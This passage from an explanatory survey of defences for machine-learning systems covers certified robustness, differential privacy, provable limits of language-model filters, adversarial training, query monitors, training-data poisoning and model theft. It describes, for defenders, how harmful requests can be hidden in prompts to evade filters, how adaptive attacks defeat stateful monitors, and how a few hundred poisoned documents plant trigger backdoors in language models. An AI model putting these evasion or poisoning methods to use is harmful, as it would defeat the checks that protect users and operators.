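The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, so no change to the input smaller than that can change which class has the highest probability.

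The reason is that changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, the classifier whose winning class loses the most votes for a given shift. In the example, a shift of 0.3 could lower the winner's probability from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 could lower it to 50%. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

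The distance here is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 could change one value by 163 levels, 100 values by 16 each, or 1,000 values by 5 each. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the change would be less than half a level per value. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes every value under it by 100 levels has a distance of about 13.6, more than twenty times the radius.

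So the certificate covers faint changes, such as those an attacker might calculate on a substitute model. It does not cover the stop signs altered with visible stickers, and it would not stop the counterfeit seller from photographing the pills in a different box. Within the radius, though, it holds against every attacker, including one who has the model's parameters and knows the defence, which no experiment can establish.

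The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. A deployer who certifies an incoming photograph learns that no alteration smaller than R produced the answer, which is useful to know before acting on it.

Certification also has practical drawbacks. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, a large collection of images in 1,000 classes. Because they estimated the probabilities from a sample, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Classifying an image without certifying it took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the vote was then too close to call for 12% of ordinary images.

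An attacker can exploit those close votes, because a change slightly smaller than R may bring the vote so near a tie that the system gives no answer. The attack then succeeds within the certified radius if the marketplace publishes unanswered photographs, but only creates extra work if the marketplace sends them to a reviewer.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues had these results on ImageNet in 2019, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

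| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A third of the images were misclassified even without an attack, and another 18% were classified correctly but had no certificate at a radius of 0.5. An attack within that radius might fail on those 18%, but the method cannot guarantee that it would.

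The table also shows that more noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognize, which is the main trade-off. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this problem by having a second smoothed model choose the noise level for each image. The paper reports gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The second model adds about 60% to the computation.

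Recent certified accuracies on easier images are much higher. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% at an L2 radius of 1.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, up from 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier method. L1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, so these results are not comparable with the L2 results. The method replaces most of the voting with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the model, so its certificates depend on how accurate the simplification is, unlike those of Cohen and colleagues.

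Another approach limits how fast a network's output can change and needs no random noise. If the output can never change faster than the input, the winning class's lead over the others gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. These certificates are certain and need no voting, but for years the method worked only on small networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled it to models with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

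None of this helps much against prompt injection, because an attacker emailing a support agent can write anything. The message doesn't have to stay close to a harmless original.

### Differential privacy and membership inference

Developers can use differential privacy to set a limit, before training starts, on how well membership inference attacks can work. Training is differentially private if changing a single record in the dataset can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each record can influence training and adding noise.

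*That which we call private* (2019) states what this means for an attacker who tries to tell members of the training set from non-members:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The limit follows almost directly from the definition. The attacker has a rule for answering "member". The false positive rate is the probability of that answer when the record was not used in training, and the true positive rate is the probability when it was. The two cases differ by one record, so the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ.

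With ε = 1, δ close to zero and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can detect at most about 0.27% of members. Suppose an HIV clinic trained its model on 1,000 patients, and the attacker tests everyone in a town of 100,000 that includes them. The attacker would wrongly name 99 people and correctly name at most about three patients.

The same limit can be put in terms of belief. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that, when δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a neighbour was in the data could become at most 2.7% sure. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) gives the formula for an attacker who starts at even odds, whose guesses are right at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) of the time. Both limits weaken quickly as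 ε grows:

| ε | Most members detected at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest certainty from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.97% |

A buyer therefore learns very little from the claim "We use differential privacy" without the value of ε, because at ε = 8 the theorem rules out almost nothing.

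Attacks on such a model may still fail, because the definition has to hold against very well-informed attackers. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the limit on attackers' advantage applies even to those who can see the whole dataset and the candidate records. Real attackers rarely know that much. The 2024 paper on large values of ε constructs a process that is not differentially private for any finite ε, yet an attacker who doesn't know the other records can guess right at most two thirds of the time. When ε is large, experiments are therefore needed to find out whether attacks would work.

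The allowance δ also matters, because a process that published each record outright with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With a million records and δ = 0.00001, it would expose about ten people. An attacker who answered "member" only after seeing a published record would always be right. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves more generally that when δ is above zero, an attacker's accuracy on the records they flag has no guaranteed limit unless they flag records often enough.

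The guarantee usually applies to one record. For a patient with five records in the dataset, the limit is based on 5ε, unless the developer treated all of a person's records as one unit. Only whoever trains the model can provide the guarantee, so a deployer who rents a model has to ask for ε, δ and the unit they apply to. The guarantee doesn't cover data the deployer supplies later, such as customer files that an agent reads while answering a question.

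### Filters for language models

Many companies use one filter to block harmful prompts before they reach a language model and another to check the model's answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter of this kind can work.

The main theorem uses cryptographic time-lock puzzles. The person who makes a puzzle can do so quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to solve it, and extra computers do not speed it up. In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the puzzle's solution will unlock it, then hides the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. Writing always involves arbitrary choices between words, and the encrypted request looks like a series of random choices. The model has time to recover the encrypted request, solve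 the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem has five premises:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's designer can query the model but cannot use its internal workings.
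- Harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a message in.
- The model is one that looks for hidden messages and obeys them.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have become real before, citing the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. The warning is fair, but it rests on precedent, and the theorem does not show that any model now on sale has this weakness. The closest case is a model with a backdoor, so the result matters more to a company that downloads weights from an unknown publisher than to one that knows how its model was trained.

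The premises also suggest ways around the theorem. A customer who can only choose from a menu of 40 requests has little room to hide a message. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the model's internal states, although a deployer who rents the model usually can't build one. Rewriting each prompt before the model sees it may destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail, but their proof covers only edits that a suitable watermark (a hidden mark in generated text) would survive.

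Their theorem on output filters applies even to filters that take longer to run than the model, but it assumes that harm is hard to recognize from the answer. Their example is a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A payment to an account that is not on the supplier list is easy to recognize, so the theorem is no reason to stop checking payments.

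Ball and colleagues' theorems support the conclusion that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety for every model. The paper concludes more broadly that safety cannot come from such filters, which the theorems do not establish. How often real filters miss real attacks has to be measured by experiment.

### The proof NIST announced in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a proof that, according to NIST, shows no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST presented it as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's attack taxonomy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

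A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt. For any large number n, the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits" must be true of some of them, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. If a checker could verify the statement for one forbidden prompt, a program could search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof, then output the prompt it was about. That program would contain little more than the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. It would be far shorter than n bits, which contradicts the verified statement. The checker can therefore never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

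The statement that the checker cannot verify is therefore about the length of computer programs. A filter has to determine whether a prompt is harmful, and no step in the proof connects the two. Vassilev nevertheless concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because nothing gets past it even though it can't verify the statement about program length. Such a filter would be useless, but the theorem sets no limit on false positives and so does not exclude it. The proof also relies on a program that can go through the forbidden prompts one by one, which requires a reliable way to recognize them.

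Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle hold the right decision for each, but Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all. This is a good reason, independent of Gödel, to distrust a filter that has passed a fixed test.

NIST uses the work to recommend red teams that keep looking for new adversarial prompts, continuous updates to block the ones they find, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly. These recommendations are sensible, but the better reason to follow them is that Nasr and colleagues, in experiments, broke most of the twelve defences they attacked. NIST's stated aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. The proof does not include costs, so it cannot help a company decide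 how many people to put on a red team or how often to update a filter.

Even a correct proof that every filter misses some attacks would apply equally to a filter that stops 99% of them and one that stops none, so it would not establish how many attacks a particular filter stops, which is the most useful thing to know. If a filter lowers an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1% per attempt, the attacker needs about 100 attempts on average instead of ten, and each extra attempt gives defenders another chance to notice them.

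### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Agents raise a related problem when they write and run their own programs, because something has to decide which ones are safe to run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that can read a program's code and has unlimited time to decide whether the program would ever perform a certain forbidden action.

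If a program breaks this rule, anyone watching will eventually see the forbidden action, but a program that obeys it may never provide evidence that it does. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not been able to settle. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. A rule that the output must not depend on a secret is even harder to check, because no method can reliably confirm every leak either.

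The theorem assumes that programs may run forever. With a time limit, a gatekeeper can always reach the right decision, but for some programs it needs about as long as the limit. The theorem also concerns the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause it, which an attacker might write.

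The gatekeeper can simply refuse the Goldbach program, because it doesn't have to decide whether every program is safe. It needs a list it can check that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It can also refuse programs that fall into neither group. For instance, a company could commit to running only programs built from a short list of approved functions, none of which can send mail or move money.

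The approval rule for the support agent's mail works the same way. Checking whether an address is new to the conversation takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result however the injection is worded. The rule does not stop an attacker who is already part of the conversation.

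## Experiments with defences for classifiers, training data and model theft

Most defences have not been proven to work, so deployers have to rely on experiments that measure how often attacks succeed against a defence. A low success rate can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak.

### Adversarial training

The defence against evasion that has held up best is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. As a formula, the developer looks for

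min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a training input, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the input, of size at most ε. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. In the inner part, the attacker finds the most damaging change within the limit, and in the outer part the developer chooses parameters that keep the loss low despite that change.

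Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it:

1. Calculate how a small change in each colour value of a training image would affect the loss.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved beyond the limit, then repeat from step 1, perhaps seven times.
4. Update the model's parameters using the altered image and its correct label.

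With seven repetitions, each update takes about eight passes through the network instead of one, so training needs roughly eight times as much computation. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design.

Adversarial training that uses a single step to generate each attack only doubles the computation needed for training, but it can fail without warning. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a model trained this way classified 85% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but none of the attacked ones.

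RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Most of its tests use the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to 8 levels out of 255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. These are the results for the most robust model in each category (CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten):

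| Images and limit | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The third column is a real achievement. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without such training below 10%.

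Robust models make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking. In the first row, the error rate rises about thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. That gap is partly due to the better designs of the best ordinary models. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the category.

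Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are attacks. Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked photograph wrong and that all mistakes are equally harmful. With the figures in the first row, adversarial training then reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than about 7% of photographs are attacks. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls to about one attack in 1,300 photographs. Adversarial training might therefore be worthwhile for a content filter with determined opponents, but it would not be for a classifier that sorts holiday pictures.

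The accuracy under attack is also an average over images the attacker did not choose. A seller of counterfeit pills can photograph them again if the first picture fails. If each of four photographs had an independent 75.3% chance of being classified correctly, the chance that at least one was misclassified would be about 68%. The real figure would probably be lower, because photographs of the same pills are not independent. It may be lower still because AutoAttack includes attacks that use the model's parameters, which this seller does not have.

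Results also depend heavily on the limit. One of the single-step methods in the 2025 paper had an accuracy under attack of 76% at a limit of 2/255, 62% at 4/255, 42% at 8/255 and 26% at 10/255. A claim of "76% robust accuracy" means little unless the vendor states the limit. Results also depend on the attack used. The 42% accuracy at 8/255 would have been 51% under a weaker standard attack.

Other defences against evasion have a much worse record. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A common reason is that the defence hides the gradients that guide an attack without removing the model's mistakes, so the attack fails to find them and the researchers conclude that there are none. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that seven of nine defences accepted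 at one leading conference in 2018 had this flaw, and that adaptive attacks got around all seven. It describes adversarial training as still robust in tests, but adds that it scales poorly to larger models and does not carry over from one kind of attack to another.

### Detectors for altered inputs

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to reject altered inputs. This appeals to deployers because they can add one without retraining anything.

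*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested ten detectors in 2017. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against attackers who did not know a detector was there. Against attackers who knew the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten defences added an extra class, "adversarial", to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks by people who did not know about it. Attackers who did know succeeded every time, and they only had to change the images about 10% more than without the defence.

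Recent detectors do better, partly because their designers now train them against adaptive attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it on altered images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. In use, the classifier predicts a class, and the system rejects the image if the verifier assigns that class too low a probability.

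In the next experiment, the attacker targeted the whole system with full knowledge of both networks. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, 57% of the successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, which wrongly rejected 5.6% of harmless images. Results were almost the same for two attack methods that the verifier had not been trained on, under the same limit. When the attack was limited by L2 distance instead, 96% got past the verifier.

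The change of distance measure may explain much of that drop. An L∞ change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 distance of about 1.7, but the L2 attack was allowed 3.0. On a set of larger photographs, where the same L∞ limit permits an L2 distance of about 5, only 38% of the L2 attacks got past. A deployer can't choose which measure an attacker will use, so it is safest to plan for the worst of these results.

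Catching 43% of attacks from someone who knows everything about the system is respectable for this field, but the verifier would still be hard to use as an alarm. If one photograph in 10,000 were an attack, it would raise about 1,300 false alarms for every real one. Adjusting it to wrongly flag 1% of harmless images would cut the detection rate to about 22%. A second recent detector, in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), had a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% when used on its own against attackers who knew how it worked, while flagging 5% of harmless inputs.

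A marketplace could use such a detector to decide which photographs a reviewer sees first. Using it to reject uploads automatically would turn away one in eighteen photographs from honest sellers.

### Comparing successive queries

A black-box attacker who adjusts a photograph until the classifier mislabels it has to submit many nearly identical photographs. A service can look for that pattern instead of checking each photograph separately.

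The best-known system of this kind is described by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*. It turns each photograph into a short fingerprint:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Lay the values out in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows.
3. Turn the contents of every window into a code with a one-way function and a secret value, so that outsiders cannot predict the codes.
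4. Keep the 50 highest codes as the fingerprint.
5. Compare them with the fingerprints of earlier queries from all accounts, and reject the new query if too many match. The usual threshold is half.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprints of two similar photographs will mostly match. The service compares fingerprints across all accounts, so opening more accounts does not help the attacker. The service can delete the stored fingerprints once a day to save space.

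In Li and colleagues' original tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands. Rejecting the flagged queries reduced the attackers' success to zero, even when they kept sending queries after the first rejection.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested Blacklight and three similar monitors against attackers who adapted, using each rejection to estimate how different the next query had to be. On CIFAR-10, six standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Blacklight, while the adapted versions succeeded 81% to 99% of the time. For each of the four monitors, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

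The monitors made attacks only slightly more expensive. One attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier needed about 1,500 queries instead of about 900, which added less than a dollar at the prices commercial image services charged. The largest reported increase in cost was about $18.

Feng and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which treated less similar photographs as matches. Blacklight then rejected 0.9% of harmless images, up from 0.2%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. At the stricter threshold, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. When Feng and colleagues ran Blacklight together with a second monitor, the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

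Even the 0.2% may be too optimistic, because it comes from a large collection of unrelated pictures. Real customers often send similar ones. An honest seller may upload eight photographs of the same lamp, and a security camera sends nearly the same picture all night. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this with sequences of 50 queries, 100 sequences of each kind:

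| Defence | Attacks flagged | Camera sequences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 of 100 | 96 to 100 of 100 |
| Blacklight, tuned for overall accuracy | 41 to 53 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The ranges cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With the default settings, a company that classifies camera footage would have blocked nearly all of its own traffic. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes the same weakness in earlier monitors, which appears, for instance, when a camera stays still for a second.

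The method in the last row, by Lee and colleagues, adds a second check by flagging a group of similar queries only if a statistical test finds a pattern in the classifier's scores over time. An attacker's queries tend to produce such a pattern because the attacker chooses each one based on the previous answer. The scores for a camera's pictures vary more independently.

This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The method raised no false alarms in 300 harmless sequences per dataset, including two other kinds of harmless sequence, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. The adaptive attack in the tests was the one from 2023, which was designed to beat the similarity check. An attacker who tried to hide the pattern in the scores might do better.

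How a system responds to an alarm affects customers as much as the threshold does. *AdvQDet* (2024) suggests answering a suspicious query with the stored answer to the earlier query it resembles. An attacker would learn nothing new from the repeated answer, and the seller with eight photographs of a lamp would get "lamp" eight times without noticing the false alarm.

None of these monitors would catch the counterfeit seller who trains a substitute model, because that seller's photographs can all be different.

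### Poisoned training data

Defenders can look for signs of poisoning in the data before training or in the model afterwards. They can also record where the data came from, which is probably the most useful of these methods after an incident.

A provenance check records each file's source, who could have changed it, and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If the hash no longer matches at training time, the file has changed since the developer recorded it. The check works well against an attacker who takes over an abandoned website after a dataset's publisher has listed its pages, but not against pages that were already poisoned when they were listed. If a supplier later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the source records to find everything that supplier delivered and retrain without it.

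Data filtering means removing suspicious records before training. How well a filter must work depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs, which researchers used to express as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that for language models the absolute number of poisoned samples matters instead. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

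Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

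The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. This result matters to more deployers than the first, because many companies fine-tune a language model on data from contractors or customers, while few train one from scratch.

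The study does not show that an outsider can plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they planted in pretraining would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

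Filtering can still be practical when so few documents are poisoned. If documents average 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would contain about 260 million documents, and about one in a million would be poisoned. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 2.6 million clean documents, too many for an analyst to review, but the developer could discard everything flagged without reviewing it. Losing 1% of the clean text would make little difference.

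A filter that removed 60% of the poisoned documents would leave 100 of the 250, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. The attacker could respond by planting 625, or 2,500 if the filter removed 90%. The number of documents the attacker must plant is therefore inversely proportional to the share the filter misses.

Gibberish is also easy to filter out, because text full of random words is unusual. In another of the study's experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Documents that teach this contain only normal English and German. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned responses to secret prompts that never appeared in its training data, so a clean-looking dataset does not rule out a backdoor.

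Backdoor scanners examine a model after it has been trained. One approach for image classifiers is to find, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the model choose that class whatever else is in the picture. If a small square in the corner makes the model label every image "authorized employee", while other classes need changes all over the image, the developer has probably found a backdoor trigger. Other scanners compare the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs with its activity on suspicious ones.

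Scanning a language model is harder because a trigger can be any sequence of words. The poisoned models in the 2025 study also behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester or a scanner trying out phrases would get no hint that a guess was close. Scanners that use gradients or internal activity need the model's weights, so a deployer who rents a model has to ask the supplier for the results.

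Researchers usually test scanners on models they poisoned themselves, so the detection rate applies only to the kinds of trigger they planted. A clean scan means only that the model probably has no backdoor of those kinds. False alarms do relatively little harm here, because a company choosing between five downloadable models can drop the one the scanner flags and choose another.

### Copied models

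Someone who copies a model through its interface needs many answers from it. A service can limit how many each customer gets, watch for customers who seem to be collecting them, make each answer less informative, or mark the model so its owner can recognize a copy.

Rate limits are the simplest measure. With a limit of 200 uploads a day, one account needs 25 days to collect 5,000 answers, but 25 accounts need only one day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the service checks new accounts. Charging for queries is a weak deterrent, because at the $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Feng and colleagues give as typical for image services, 100,000 answers cost $100 to $150. Among honest customers, rate limits burden the largest ones, such as a pharmacy chain that uploads its whole catalogue in an afternoon, but a service can give these customers a higher limit once it has verified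 them.

Detecting model theft from queries requires a different monitor from Blacklight, because someone who wants to reproduce a whole classifier benefits from varied queries. Feng and colleagues also treat attacks that use a copied model as a separate problem. A suitable monitor would compare each customer's queries with what customers normally send. Most sellers photograph a few kinds of product, so an account that steadily works through every category would stand out, but so would a wholesaler or a new customer testing the service before signing a contract.

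Output perturbation means rounding the model's scores, adding noise to them or returning only the final answer. This slows several kinds of attack, and Lee and colleagues consider it an easy defence against evasion attacks that rely on scores. It is weaker against attacks that need only the final answer. Some of those attacks beat the Blacklight defence 98% of the time in the 2023 tests.

Hiding the scores gives a copier less information, but every answer still provides a correctly labelled training example. To spoil those examples, the service would have to give wrong labels. If it mislabelled 5% of queries, honest customers would get wrong answers at the same rate, while the copier could often still train a useful model from the other 95%. Hiding the scores also affects honest customers who use them to decide which photographs need human review, for example by sending a reviewer every photograph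 with a score between 40% and 60%.

A watermark may help an owner prove that a model was copied, though it does not prevent copying. The owner trains the model to give chosen, odd answers to a set of secret inputs, and later tests a suspected copy on the same inputs. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs, and an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of giving the chosen answer to each, independently of the others. The chance that it would match on 12 or more is less than one in ten million. Honest customers hardly notice the watermark, as long as they don't send inputs similar to the secret ones.

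The calculation protects innocent competitors from false accusations, but it does not show that a real copy would be caught. If the copier never sent anything resembling the secret inputs, the copy may not have learned the odd answers. The owner also has to query the copy, which is impossible if a competitor uses it only internally.

A test of any of these measures should report how accurate the copied model becomes after a given number of queries, with and without the defence, and how much the defence worsens the service for honest customers. A claim such as "our defence reduces extraction by 40%" is too vague, because it could mean that the copy is useless or that the copier needs an extra week.

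### How one defence can weaken another

Researchers usually test a defence against the attack it is meant to stop. A deployed model faces many kinds of attack, and defending against one can make another easier. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2023), Duddu and colleagues built a framework for predicting these side effects and tested some of its predictions by experiment.

*Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences against one attack affect a model's vulnerability to others, gives the example that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks. It names overfitting and memorization, which Duddu and colleagues identified, as key causes. Adversarial training trains the model to give the right answer for every training record and for everything close to it. The model may then be more confident around records it has trained on than around new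 ones, and membership inference attacks use that difference to tell which records were in the training data. A clinic that hardened its diagnostic model against altered scans could therefore make it easier to find out who its patients are.

According to *Amulet*, adversarial training can also increase unfairness, for instance if a model loses more accuracy on some groups of people than on others. The average losses in the RobustBench table would not show this.

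Watermarks are also likely to conflict with backdoor defences. The kind of watermark described above is a backdoor that the owner planted, so a scanner may flag it. Further training on clean data, which weakens backdoors, may weaken the watermark too.

Some interactions are helpful. For example, returning only the final answer makes evasion, extraction and membership inference all somewhat harder. But *Amulet* notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind these interactions, so a deployer cannot look up the effect of a particular combination. The practical alternative is to rerun the tests for the other attacks whenever a defence changes. For the clinic, this means measuring membership inference before and after adversarial training.

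### What fixed datasets and small changes leave out

Experiments are better at showing that a defence fails than that it works. One successful adaptive attack shows that the tested version fails under the tested threat model, while an unsuccessful one shows only that those attackers could not break it in the time they had. RobustBench therefore treats standard and adaptive attacks as complementary, and welcomes outside evaluations that lower a model's score.

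Breaking defences may also be getting easier. In early 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested had a 21% success rate against real research defences when given each defence's paper and code. Models have become much more capable since then, so defenders should not assume that only a few specialists will be able to carry out adaptive attacks.

The same project suggests that research defences are far from being products. The team selected 211 papers with public code, tried to run the code, and reproduced 46. The usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions. A deployer may therefore have to rebuild a promising defence, and the rebuilt version may not match the published success rate.

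The experiments are also limited by their images. A CIFAR-10 photograph is only 32 pixels wide, and Bunzel points out that the standard datasets have not changed for years. A marketplace receives large, cluttered photographs of products that did not exist when it trained its classifier, so its error rate would change over time even without an attacker. The 2017 tests, in which two detectors helped only on simple images, show that a defence that works on simple images can fail on harder ones.

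Researchers limit attacks to small changes because this makes experiments comparable and guarantees that the correct label stays the same. The results therefore do not cover a sticker or a different box, and neither do the certificates from randomized smoothing.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests defences against visible printed patches that stop a system from recognizing objects. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD remained robust. The relatively robust defences used complex or random processing, or looked for properties that patches share.

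Even when changes to the image are kept small, a standard attack may not resemble a real one. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes can be easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. A detector could therefore do well against AutoAttack by recognizing patterns specific to that attack.

A deployer can fill part of the gap with a small test of its own. The marketplace could give a few employees some pill packets, a phone and two days to get a photograph past the classifier by any method they like. Their success rate would not be comparable with benchmark results, but the marketplace could use the photographs that got through to decide what to fix first.

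## Experiments with defences for language models and agents

Researchers define attacks on language models by the attacker's goal, because they cannot limit the size of a change to the input as they do in image tests. In AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for agents that use tools, each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, such as emailing a file to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The benchmark includes ready-made prompt injections, and researchers can add their own.

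### Where a defence can act

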